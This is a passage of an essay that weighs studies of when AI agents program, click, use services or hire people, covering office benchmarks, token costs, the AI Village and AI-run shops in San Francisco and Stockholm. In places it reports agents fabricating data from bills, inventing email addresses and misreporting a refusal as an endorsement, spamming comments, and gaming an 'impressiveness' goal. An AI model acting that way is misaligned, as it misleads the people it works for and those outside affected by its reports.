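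An agent also has to know when to use code. When Song and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a smaller model, the full system completed 43.43 per cent of tasks, fewer than the screen operator had completed without a programmer.

### Longer office jobs

Most OSWorld tasks would take a person a few minutes. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, assembled 100 longer jobs from real office requests, such as reformatting a paper or calculating a payroll. People needed 2.32 hours on average to do one. The researchers ran three versions of CoAct-1's design, all with the newer model Kimi K2.6, on these jobs and on OSWorld's office tasks:

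| Version | OSWorld office tasks | OfficeVal |
|---|---|---|
| Code and screen | 77.58 | 13.77 |
| Screen only | 68.90 | 0.78 |
| Code only | 55.62 | 14.41 |

On the short tasks, the agent did best when it could use both code and the screen, and worst with code alone. On the long tasks, it did slightly better with code alone than with both, and scored almost nothing with the screen alone.

Part of the explanation is that a script can replace hundreds of clicks, each of which could go wrong. An agent that gets each click right 99 per cent of the time and can't undo its mistakes has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 11 clicks, but only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300.

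The scoring also differs. OSWorld checks whether the computer has reached the right state, and its tasks often involve operating an application. OfficeVal judges only the finished files, which a script can often edit without opening the application at all. It gives each job a score of

*U* × max(0, *S*) / *S*_max

where *U* is 1 if the file passes every basic check, such as opening properly and remaining editable, and 0 otherwise. *S* adds points for each requirement met and subtracts points for damage, and *S*_max is the most points available. The total is out of 100. One bad edit that leaves a file unusable therefore cancels two hours of good work.

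Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that coding agents can replace screen-operating agents in general. Kimi K2.6's near-zero score when working through the screen also doesn't mean that these jobs require a program. In their tests, people working without AI help scored 27.79, counting the best submission for each job, and they presumably did most of the work by clicking and typing in ordinary office software.

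The advantage of code on short tasks may also be shrinking. Adding code to a screen operator raised success on OSWorld's office tasks by 21 points in the 2025 experiment and by 9 points with Kimi K2.6. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a smaller gain is what we would expect if agents are getting better at clicking.

### Where the token savings come from

Code can save money even when an agent would have succeeded without it. At every step, the model has to read the task and the whole record so far again. Suppose the task takes up *Q* tokens, and each of *T* steps adds *s* tokens of actions and results. The total number of tokens the model has to read is then

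*TQ* + *sT*(*T* − 1)/2

Suppose a task has a 2,000-token description and produces 40,000 tokens of actions and results. If the agent spreads the work over 80 steps, the model reads about 1.74 million tokens in total, because it rereads the earlier text at each step. If a few scripts let the agent do the same work in 40 larger steps, the model reads about 860,000. The cost falls by a smaller proportion, because suppliers charge less for text that the model has recently processed.

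A program can also process intermediate results without passing them to the model. For example, a script can check everyone's expenses and return only the people over budget. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that letting a model call tools from code cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37 per cent, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose slightly, from 25.6 to 28.5 per cent on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5 to 51.2 per cent on a test for general assistants.

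Filtering web pages with code has had a similar effect. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* reports that it improved performance by an average of 11 per cent on two tests of web research, while using 24 per cent fewer input tokens. On one of them, BrowseComp, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 33.3 to 46.6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrives with smarter search and coding skills*.

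A much larger figure, a 98.7 per cent saving in tokens, comes from a worked example in Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*. (MCP is a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data.) In the example, an agent copies a meeting transcript from an online folder into a sales record. With direct tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, and the model also has to read the description of every available tool. Code lets the agent load only the descriptions it needs, which reduces the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

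This illustrates a favourable case, and an agent can get much of the same saving without writing a program. Anthropic used a ready-made tool-search function to cut the text a model had to read before starting work from about 77,000 tokens to about 8,700.

Anthropic, which sells these features, also says that an agent gains little from a program when it needs only a single call or a quick lookup. Developers also have to provide a secure place to run the code and monitor what it does, and token counts don't include that overhead.

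### The same abilities through different tools

An agent that can already run code may still work more cheaply with one set of tools than another. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, compared three sets:

- the agent's default tools, which include a shell and separate functions for reading, searching and editing files
- a shell with functions for reading and searching files, but none for editing them
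- a single tool that runs Python or shell code.

They gave these tools to two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The agents worked on 93 computing tasks, such as processing data, and 100 repairs to existing software, and attempted each task three times with each set of tools. The table compares the single code tool with whichever of the other sets was cheaper:

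| Tasks | Agent | Change in cost | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.00 |
| Computing | Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | +2.51 |
| Software repairs | Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) | −1.67 |
| Software repairs | Codex | −19.9% | +0.33 |

None of the changes in pass rate was statistically significant. The restriction affected what the agents spent much more than what they achieved.

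Codex saved money on repairs by combining several operations in one script. It made about 18 requests to the model per task with either set of tools, but 17.1 tool calls instead of 22.9. It also wrote its scripts to return less text, and the 99th percentile of result length fell from about 40,000 characters to about 17,000. Yang and colleagues enforced the restriction on Codex only through instructions, though they found very few recorded uses of the forbidden editing tool.

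Claude Code didn't combine operations in this way on repairs. With its default tools, it could change a passage in a file with one editing call, but with the code tool it had to write a script. Its output grew by 40 per cent, and by more on tasks that needed more editing. Failed attempts added most of the remaining cost. On the 49 repairs that Claude Code usually completed with every set of tools, the code tool cost only 4.1 per cent more, although the output was still much longer.

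All three tool sets let the agent run code, since even the default tools include a shell. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the effect of the interface rather than the value of programming. Measuring that value would have required a fourth set with no way to run code. Even that would make little sense for the repairs, where the goal is to change a program.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11,700 attempts to fix software bugs. Three models fixed about as many bugs with only a Python tool as with only a shell, but took fewer steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 55 steps with Python and 80 with the shell. The largest savings for any model were 41.6 per cent of steps and 56.3 per cent of tokens. An agent with a shell could have done the same thing in 97 of the 100 Python actions that the researchers inspected, but agents using Python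 saved steps and tokens by doing more in each step.

All three models became more consistent when Xu and colleagues added simple ready-made functions for searching, viewing and editing files to the shell. For Qwen3-Coder, the weakest model, the average chance of fixing a bug in all of nine attempts rose from 2.0 to 9.4 per cent, and faulty edits fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per attempt. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance rose only from 25.2 to 28.3 per cent, and input tokens rose by 20 per cent. A developer who cares more about avoiding mistakes than about cost might therefore prefer the ready-made functions, especially with a weak model.

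### Failing or paying more

Code was usually cheaper when an agent had to repeat an operation, connect several tools or find a few facts in a large amount of data. It had little or no advantage for single calls and quick lookups, and Claude Code gained nothing from using scripts to edit existing software.

Agents that really had to do without code needed more resources and failed more often, though how much more often depended heavily on the task. On CodeAct's harder tasks, GPT-4 without code achieved 72 per cent of its success rate with code. On OSWorld, the screen-only version of CoAct-1 achieved 83 per cent of the full system's success rate. With Kimi K2.6, the figure was 89 per cent on OSWorld's office tasks, but only 6 per cent of the full system's score on OfficeVal.

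These results are strong evidence that programming is useful. On long jobs with files, agents had some success with it and almost none without it. The results are much weaker evidence that programming is necessary. If a drop in score showed necessity, clicking would be even more necessary than programming on OSWorld, since CoAct-1 lost 25 points without its screen operator and only 10 without its programmer.

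None of the agents could pay somebody else to do the work, either, but OfficeVal allows a rough comparison with hiring. In its main experiment, agents worked through scripts and couldn't operate the screen. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 17.91 at $1.48 per job, and Qwen3.7-Plus scored 17.51 at $0.22. OfficeVal puts the average market price of having a person do a job at $6.86. The human score of 27.79 assumes choosing the better of two people's work, so an agent would have to pay at least twice that price to match it. Programming was therefore much cheaper than hiring, but an agent with about $14 per job and no access to code could have bought better files than any tested model produced.

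## What agents do when they may choose their means

Experiments that fix an agent's means can show what code achieves, but not whether the agent would choose it. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave people and AI agents the same 16 office jobs, let them choose their means, and recorded how each did the work.

The jobs covered data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design. They included matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page. The researchers hired 48 freelancers, three for each job, who could use any software they liked. Four agents also attempted every job: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. This gave 64 agent records. All four agents could click and type on a screen as well as run commands.

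Agents and people broke the jobs into much the same steps but carried them out differently. To turn share prices into a presentation, people worked in programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents mostly wrote Python and shell commands. Agents used programs in 93.8 per cent of cases, equivalent to 60 of the 64 records. In data analysis and administration tasks, the agents that didn't use programs had got stuck looking for files on a website. Wang and colleagues think these agents would very likely have programmed if they had got further.

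The agents used programs even for design. For the landing page, one version of OpenHands drew an image with a Python library and the other wrote a web page in HTML. ChatGPT Agent used its built-in image generator. The researchers count that generator as a programmatic tool, but an agent that calls it is using somebody else's software. The 93.8 per cent may therefore overstate how often agents wrote their own code. For ChatGPT Agent and Manus, the researchers also had to infer the actions from screenshots and the thoughts the agents displayed.

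Some of the programming began after an agent had trouble with a graphical interface. ChatGPT Agent tried to use the design program Figma, spent many steps trying to work out the controls, and then went back to writing code. One of the freelancers also abandoned a means that was going badly, but moved away from automation rather than toward it. Given pictures of bills, this person looked for software that could read the figures, disliked the results and gave up on it.

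An agent given the bills failed to extract the figures, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. When the researchers showed it how a person had done the job, it looked at the bills one by one, which it could have done from the start, and got the figures right.

### What the agents' work cost

The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per job, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. On jobs that both agents and people completed, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time.

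The agents also failed far more often. The paper puts their success rates 32.5 to 49.5 per cent below those of people, and the rates in its appendix give a similar gap of about 32 to 50 percentage points. Dividing the cost of a job by the success rate gives a rough cost per successful job:

| Worker | Cost per job | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $24.79 | 84.6% | $29.30 |
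| OpenHands with GPT-4o | $0.94 | 34.5% | $2.72 |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | $2.39 | 50.3% | $4.75 |

People cost about 26 times as much as the GPT-4o agent and 10 times as much as the Claude agent, or about 11 and 6 times as much after allowing for failures. The agents' true cost advantage is probably smaller, because an agent that fails a job once may well fail it again, and the success rates give credit for partly completed jobs.

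Somebody also has to find the failures, which is hard when an agent invents figures. If checking a job costs the same whoever did it, and the check catches every failure, the Claude agent is cheaper than people until a check costs about $30, and the GPT-4o agent until about $15. Checking a spreadsheet against five bills should cost much less than that, but checking a financial report could easily cost more.

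These savings come from comparing agents with people, so they don't explain why the agents programmed. An agent that did everything by clicking might also have been much cheaper than a freelancer. The agents also did worse in engineering, the work closest to programming, than in writing, with average success rates of 25.0 per cent and 64.6 per cent. In the engineering jobs, setting up software and starting servers caused more trouble than the code itself.

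These models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The failure rates in the table are therefore out of date. But the index measures the quality of the finished work, so it doesn't show whether newer agents still prefer to program.

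### Coding agents that mostly clicked

More recent evidence on what agents prefer comes from November 2026. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, tested agents on 300 tasks across 20 websites modelled on services such as Slack, Notion and Airbnb. Five of the agents used products made for programmers, namely Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Each had a shell and could write files, but it also had a set of ready-made browser tools for clicking, typing and reading pages. The last two columns show each kind of call as a share of all the agent's tool calls:

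| Agent | Tasks completed | Browser tools | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 83.8% | 3.7% |
| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 88.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7% | 87.0% | 5.1% |
| OpenCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 84.0% | 10.3% |

This looks like the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found, partly because the researchers counted different things. One shell command can rename 500 files, while one click does very little, so counting calls makes programming look rarer than counting tasks does. Claude Code ran 341 shell commands in 300 tasks. If it had spread them evenly, it would have used at least one in every task, and the share of tasks involving a program would have been 100 per cent.

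That can't explain the results for Codex and Kimi. Codex ran six shell commands and Kimi ran 43, so they used the shell in at most 2 and 14 per cent of tasks, respectively. The case of Codex is less certain, because the totals leave out 7,199 calls to the "exec" tool, which Kerboua and colleagues treat as part of Codex's own machinery. If Codex used that tool to run short scripts that operated the browser, it programmed much more than the totals show.

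The set-up also favoured clicking. The agents' browser was already logged in, whereas a shell script would probably have had to log in separately. The researchers also barred the agents from running their own JavaScript in the browser, the obvious way to automate a web page. In the earlier study, many of the jobs started and ended with files, which a Python script can handle directly, but here the result usually had to appear on a website. In one task, Codex wrote six files of code on its own computer but failed to get all of them into the online folder the user wanted.

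Most of the tasks also involved little repetition. A typical one asks the agent to find the fastest flight from New York to Los Angeles on a given day, or to write a page summarising a support ticket. The five agents averaged about 28 to 37 tool calls per task. They seldom reached the limit of 50 browser actions per task; only 14.5 per cent of failed attempts did. The full set of tasks cost $166 with Codex and $386 with Claude Code, or about $0.55 and $1.29 per task, so the agents had little financial reason to write a program.

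### Open-ended goals

The agents in both studies knew what they had to deliver. Agents in the AI Village, the AI Digest project that organised the story reading in San Francisco, often have to work that out for themselves. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own computer with internet access, on which it can click, type and run commands. The agents talk in a group chat and usually get a new goal every week. AI Digest keeps a timeline of these goals, but language models write the summaries, which come with a warning that they may be inaccurate. The project's staff have also published their own analyses, which are more reliable where the two disagree.

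In October 2025, the staff told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the agents spent the first three days building a benefits screener, a web page that helps people see which public benefits they may qualify for. They collected details of benefit programmes in countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria, and turned the eligibility conditions into rules a computer could check. One agent, Claude Opus 4.1, later built a separate version that covered six countries.

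The agents then had to find people who would use it. They planned to advertise on Reddit, but the site blocked their computers, so they emailed more than 50 charities. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that one charity, Heifer International, wrote back to two of the agents and turned both down, although according to the headline of the summary no charity responded.

Most of the emails probably never arrived. Tekofsky found that the Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails for this goal and the next, but had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone. Several agents also reported Heifer's refusal as an endorsement, and one email claimed that the charity was deploying the tool globally. The agents spent their last day trying to correct a missing two-space indent in a file they couldn't upload.

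Once the screener worked, it could have served a million people almost as easily as one. But the agents couldn't find a first user, and more programming would not have helped. It is hard to say whether they built the screener because they thought it was the best way to reduce poverty or because they knew how to.

For other goals, the agents relied on services that already existed. In the spring of 2025, four agents had to raise money for charity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes how it set up a page on the fundraising site JustGiving, tweeted, sent out a press release and wrote a forum post. The campaign raised $1,984 with help from people in the group chat, and none of this required new software.

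Tekofsky gives more examples in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* The agents sold $200 of merchandise, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers to its newsletter in a week. In a chess tournament, only agents using Stockfish, an existing chess program, won by checkmate. An agent that wrote its own chess program would have had little chance of making a better one.

When the staff let the agents choose their own goals in December 2025, their choices varied widely. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard that showed what everyone was doing, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote letters to people about philosophy, and GPT-5 tried to empty its inbox. DeepSeek may have chosen its project more because of its tools than its preferences. The model can't process images, so the staff had given it a command line and no way to click.

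### The Village in 2026

The agents got the fundraising goal again in 2026. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that much stronger models raised only $510, about a quarter of the earlier total. They produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but advertised mostly to other AI agents. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. It had probably automated the commenting, and it is hard to see how the comments would have brought in donations.

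Tekofsky attributes the fall in donations mainly to a loss of human interest, so it does not show that websites raise less money than tweets. In 2025 most of the donors were people who watched the agents and could talk to them in the chat, but by 2026 the chat was closed to humans and AI agents were no longer a novelty.

The agents also built things for goals that had little to do with software. Early in the year, when they had to get a park cleaned, they built an elaborate system for recruiting volunteers, which AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports attracted 13 sign-ups. In June, when the goal was to reduce global suffering, the strongest agents built a website on 14 first-aid topics, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026). A group of weaker agents tried to score well on "impressiveness" by running millions of arithmetic loops, until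 a staff member stepped in.

Agents in 2026 seem to have turned to building software more readily than those that raised money in 2025, but the rules had changed. After the trouble with the emails, the staff told the agents to stop sending unsolicited messages. Binksmith explains that by June 2026 an agent needed approval before it contacted anyone new or posted on a site meant for people. The staff also gave every agent an account for storing code and a way to put websites online. Publishing a website had become much easier than sending an email, and an agent that sensibly took effort into account would have built more websites for that reason alone.

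There is also reason for caution because the Village runs only one instance of most models, each instance carries memories from earlier goals that may affect what it does next, and the agents imitate one another. Tekofsky calls the results existence proofs, meaning that they show agents can behave in a certain way, but not how often they would.

### Habit, skill and cost

Developers train current models heavily on code, so agents may program out of habit even where another means would be better, like the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. The web text they learn from also contains a vast amount of code but few records of which buttons people clicked. Wang and colleagues find the agents' preference for programming understandable in fields such as engineering, which the training covers well. For design, they suggest that models may be better at editing an image with code than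 through a graphical interface.

But training can also make an agent prefer code by making it so much better at coding than at clicking that writing a script really does take it less effort. Such a difference in skill seems to explain why ChatGPT Agent gave up on Figma better than habit does, since it tried clicking and did badly.

If agents have a habit of programming, the evidence suggests it isn't strong enough to make them program in every situation. The agents in WebArena-Pro made most of their tool calls to the browser, even though they ran inside products made for writing software. Agents in the Village raised money through a fundraising page and used somebody else's program to beat each other at chess. But this doesn't show that they compared the time or effort each method would take. They may have used whichever tools the developers gave them, or copied what people usually do to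 raise money.

Training also makes it harder to draw conclusions from agreement between agents. Developers have strong reasons to train models on code, whatever goals the models will later have. They can sell the result or use it themselves, and a computer can test whether a program works, which makes it easy to reward good answers. If several developers separately decide to do this, their agents will all tend to program, even if no agent has worked out that programming would serve its goal. The four agents in the study by Wang and colleagues provide even less independent evidence than four agents built on separately developed models would, because all of them ran on GPT or Claude models.

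Bostrom's idea of convergence is that agents with different goals find the same means useful. Developers can converge in a similar way. A skill that helps many customers is worth paying for once, so companies with different plans all invest in it. This is a good reason to expect the agents people use to program, but a poor reason to expect an agent without the skill, like the pie robot, to try to acquire it. The agents' preference for programming could also disappear without any change in their goals, for instance if developers found a cheap way to train them to click well.

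### An experiment that could separate them

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kerboua and colleagues varied how much training in code an agent had or how many resources each means required. An experiment that varied both could distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers would make three copies of one model and train the first mostly on programming, the second mostly on operating software through the screen, and the third equally on both. They would measure what each copy spends on a task when it may only write code and when it may only click. Then they would let each copy choose between the two methods on jobs ranging from renaming one invoice to renaming a thousand. Each copy would spend from a fixed budget, and any savings would have to help it reach its goal, since otherwise it would have no reason to economise.

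Suppose writing and testing a script costs one copy 60 cents, and renaming an invoice by clicking costs it 3 cents. If running the script costs almost nothing, the script breaks even at 20 invoices. The researchers could then charge 60 cents for access to a place to run code, which would raise the break-even point to 40.

An agent that compares costs should start writing scripts at around 20 invoices, and at around 40 after the price rise. An agent acting out of habit would write a script even for three invoices, or would not respond to the new price. If skill explains the difference between the copies, each should switch to scripts near its own break-even point, and the copy with the most training in code should usually switch at the fewest invoices.

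To test for convergence among agents, the researchers would also have to vary the goals. Some copies might want to supply pies, others to raise money for a charity or catalogue a museum's collection. If copies with different goals and different training all turned to code once a job was large enough, that would be evidence that agents converge on programming. If only the copies with heavy training in code did so, the developers' choices would better explain the result. It would also be informative if a copy with little training in code still paid the charge for access, because it would be making a small effort to acquire the means.

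Training the copies would be the hardest part, because a copy that has seen little code may also be worse at reasoning in general, or may never think of writing a script. The researchers would have to check that every copy can write the script when asked. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish an agent that prefers to click from one that doesn't know how to program.

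## Ends that need physical work, permission or local knowledge

The jobs in those studies ended in a file or on a web page, so a good enough program could in principle have done any of them from start to finish. But a program can't paint a wall or sign a lease, and it won't account for a kitchen's missing stove unless somebody has recorded that it's missing. If agents can manage with ready-made services and hired people, this kind of work should show it most clearly.

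The best-documented attempt is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. In spring 2026, Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The shop opened in April and sells books, candles, games and its own branded goods. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna runs the shop by email, phone and card, and watches it through security cameras.

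### Finding staff

Luna advertised on the recruitment site Indeed and held about 20 interviews over Google Meet with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. It hired two full-time workers, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Luna also commissioned a muralist, registered the shop for rubbish collection and arranged for a security firm to install an alarm.

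Luna could do all this without writing any code. It used the job site and the telephone much as a human shopkeeper would, and it found the people who painted the wall and stood behind the counter through services that anyone can use. It may well have written code for other purposes, since it also updates the shop's website. For a single mural, hiring would probably be the cheapest option even if a machine could paint, as it was for the first three sales reports in the earlier cost example.

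Andon Labs, however, had already done several things that Luna couldn't do in its own name. The company had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and obtained the permits, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. It legally employs the staff, guarantees their pay, and steps in on personnel questions, such as what to pay someone whose shift Luna cancelled without warning. It also runs a system that checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule.

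People were involved at every stage when Luna dismissed a worker that summer. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Staff at the lab eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

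Luna was still passive with a stronger model. In July, when it was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna logged the incident as "no issue", News Anyway reports.

Andon Labs chose some of this supervision because it wants to make sure that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI alone. A less careful owner could let an agent dismiss people by itself. The company's role in the lease and permits is harder to do without, because a landlord and a city want a person or company they can hold responsible. Luna's experience is therefore good evidence that an agent can get people to work for it when a company backs it. An agent acting alone would first have to persuade someone to take on Andon Labs's role, which is a bigger request than any in the persuasion experiments.

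### What the shop has cost

Luna offered its store lead $21 an hour, and he negotiated $24. At that rate, two people working 40 hours a week cost $1,920 a week, and the fiftieth week costs as much as the first. An agent that relies on people therefore gives up the main economic advantage of code, which is that it costs little to run again once written.

By April the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the shop had taken in about $20,000, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports. That is roughly $130 a day, just over a quarter of the amount Luna had calculated.

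The AI itself had also cost about $20,000 by then. At $4,000 a month, Luna was about as expensive as a full-time clerk paid $24 an hour.

Just over $60,000 of the budget was left, but the real loss is probably well over $40,000, because Andon Labs must have paid some of the bills separately. If the takings went back into the budget, Luna had spent about $60,000. After five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI ($20,000), that would leave only $2,500 for all the stock and wages.

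The losses had other causes besides the cost of people. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter for the news site SFGATE who found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell him a soda, so he had to pick up a telephone and order it from Luna, which misinterpreted the order as a request for a lollipop.

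Two doctors who visited in June had more trouble. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty had no authority to accept any form of payment. The doctors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna over failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the two mugs they had ordered arrived broken. The employee could have handed them the mugs in the shop, so the agent caused the delay.

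Andon Labs has had better results with a simpler business. Before the shop, it worked with Anthropic on an agent that sold snacks in Anthropic's office. The agent lost money at first, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The Next Web reports that the loss-making weeks largely disappeared after the agent got a newer model, a customer database, inventory tools and payment links, though Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts and impostors. Petersson now doubts that people could do much better with the vending machine. Software written by other people seems to have helped the agent a lot, but the agent had no landlord to satisfy, no rota to keep and far fewer things to sell than the shop.

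### Orders that go through and shouldn't

Andon Labs also has an agent called Mona running a café in Stockholm. In the first week of inventory, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. According to the lab's account, relayed in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling.

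Neither order contained anything that would make a supplier's computer reject it. The eggs were in stock, the address was valid and the card worked. An agent that was better at programming would have made the same mistake if it didn't know about the stove.

The coding agent that Ivanov and colleagues tested in business software had a related problem, since a bad purchase there usually produced no error either. In one task, a customer needs 40 chairs within seven days and another needs 30 within ten. Both will pay $300 a chair, so a gross margin of 25 per cent means paying suppliers no more than $225. Suppose, using invented figures, that one supplier delivers in five days for $220 a chair but has only 50 chairs, while another takes nine days and charges $190. The agent should buy 40 chairs from the fast supplier for the first customer and 30 from the slow one for the second. But if it starts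 by buying the second customer's chairs from the fast supplier, that supplier has only 20 left for the first customer. Each purchase is within the price limit and produces no error, but the first customer doesn't get all 40 chairs on time.

More constraints give an agent more chances to go wrong like this. Better models can reduce such failures, because everything the agent needs to know about the chairs is in the database. The agent could also write a program to check its plan against every rule before buying anything. Checking the order would not have helped with the missing stove, a problem Mona could have solved with one message to a barista.

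Hired people can supply local knowledge without being asked. In San Francisco, the clerk sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store". Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post by Luna, however, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. Luna may make most of the decisions while the clerk makes the ones that keep its mistakes from causing problems.

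This help has limits when the staff are the only safeguard. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the workers paid attention to it. The Stockholm café has passed a labour inspection, but its sales are no better than the shop's. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café records fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the AI costs as much as the café takes in, or more.

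### Hiring for one errand

RentAHuman, a website that attracted press attention in 2026, offers AI agents a way to hire people for single tasks, such as photographing a building. A requester posts a public listing that describes the task and states the price, the number of people wanted and the evidence that will count as proof. People then apply. The listing later shows whether the requester has assigned the task, cancelled it or marked it as completed.

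An agent doesn't have to write a program to fill in such a listing, but few seem to have done so. On 31 May 2026, YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected every listing that searches of RentAHuman and a smaller rival returned. After he removed advertisements and other posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything, 779 remained, all but one of them from RentAHuman. The site's labels attributed 676 to humans and 72 to agents or bots, with 31 marked "other":

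| Label of requester | Listings | Asked for physical action | Asked for a photo as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 676 | 44.7% | 35.1% |
| Agent or bot | 72 | 75.0% | 56.9% |

So at most about one listing in eight came from a requester not labelled as human, even though the site became known for letting AI hire people. The labels are also unreliable, because users or the platforms supply them, and a person could have written a listing labelled as an agent's, or the reverse. The 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, so a few busy accounts could have posted many of them.

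Agents can't do physical work or go and look at things themselves, so it would make sense for them to ask for physical work more often than people do, and to ask for photographs. But 30 of the 72 agent listings were for research fieldwork, compared with under 8 per cent of the human listings. YeckehZaare noticed the difference only after examining the data, so he treats it as a hypothesis to test on a new set of listings.

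We know even less about how many of these tasks anyone completed. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779, and only about half of all the listings had received an application. The listings don't show payments, so a completed task can look much the same as one that someone applied for and then abandoned. Other marketplaces of this kind were almost empty. The smaller rival had one listing in May and no open ones in August, while a third site had none in May and four in August.

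One possible explanation is that agents have little need for errands. People mostly give them work on computers, and their owners may not let them pay strangers. Errands also take extra work to verify, because an agent has to say in advance what will count as evidence and then interpret whatever comes back. A photograph can mislead an agent about something a person in the room would see at once, as Luna's trouble with the electrical cover showed.

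### Robots instead of people

If a robot could do the physical work, an agent could control it with tool calls or its own programs, and code could do much more in the physical world. Petersson has joked that "There's no API for a coffee maker" (an API is an interface that lets one program operate another). Even if a coffee maker had an API, somebody would have to put the cup in place, refill the beans and wipe up spills, as Chip.pl's *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (2026) points out.

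The Chinese company AGIBOT has also tried to give those jobs to robots. It put six of them to work in a convenience store, from the lunch rush through the evening rush and the night to the preparations for breakfast. Each had arms and a wheeled base, which is enough on a flat shop floor. The company made the work harder by putting ordinary and sugar-free cola together, moving chewing gum to different shelves and blocking the aisles with people and boxes.

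By AGIBOT's count, the robots completed 1,730 tasks, including 147 coffees, 126 breakfast orders and 128 table cleanings. Four of the six robots passed the company's own test. The largest group, 683 tasks, was greeting or serving customers, which is hard to compare with a task like lifting a cup. Chip.pl calculates an average of about 12 tasks per robot per hour if all six worked for 24 hours, but warns that nobody outside the company knows how long each one worked or how difficult its tasks were.

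Writing the programs may not be the most expensive part of using robots. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* put the cost of a finished robot program at $55, including failed attempts. Andon Market's store lead earns that in less than two and a half hours, so an agent would soon recover the money if shop work were equally cheap to program. But it would still need the robots, someone to repair them and someone to handle whatever the programs didn't cover. Hongqi Chain, a Chinese retailer, gave up in July 2026 on a robotic sales system it had worked on since 2025, because it saw too little economic reason to continue.

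### How long AI will depend on people

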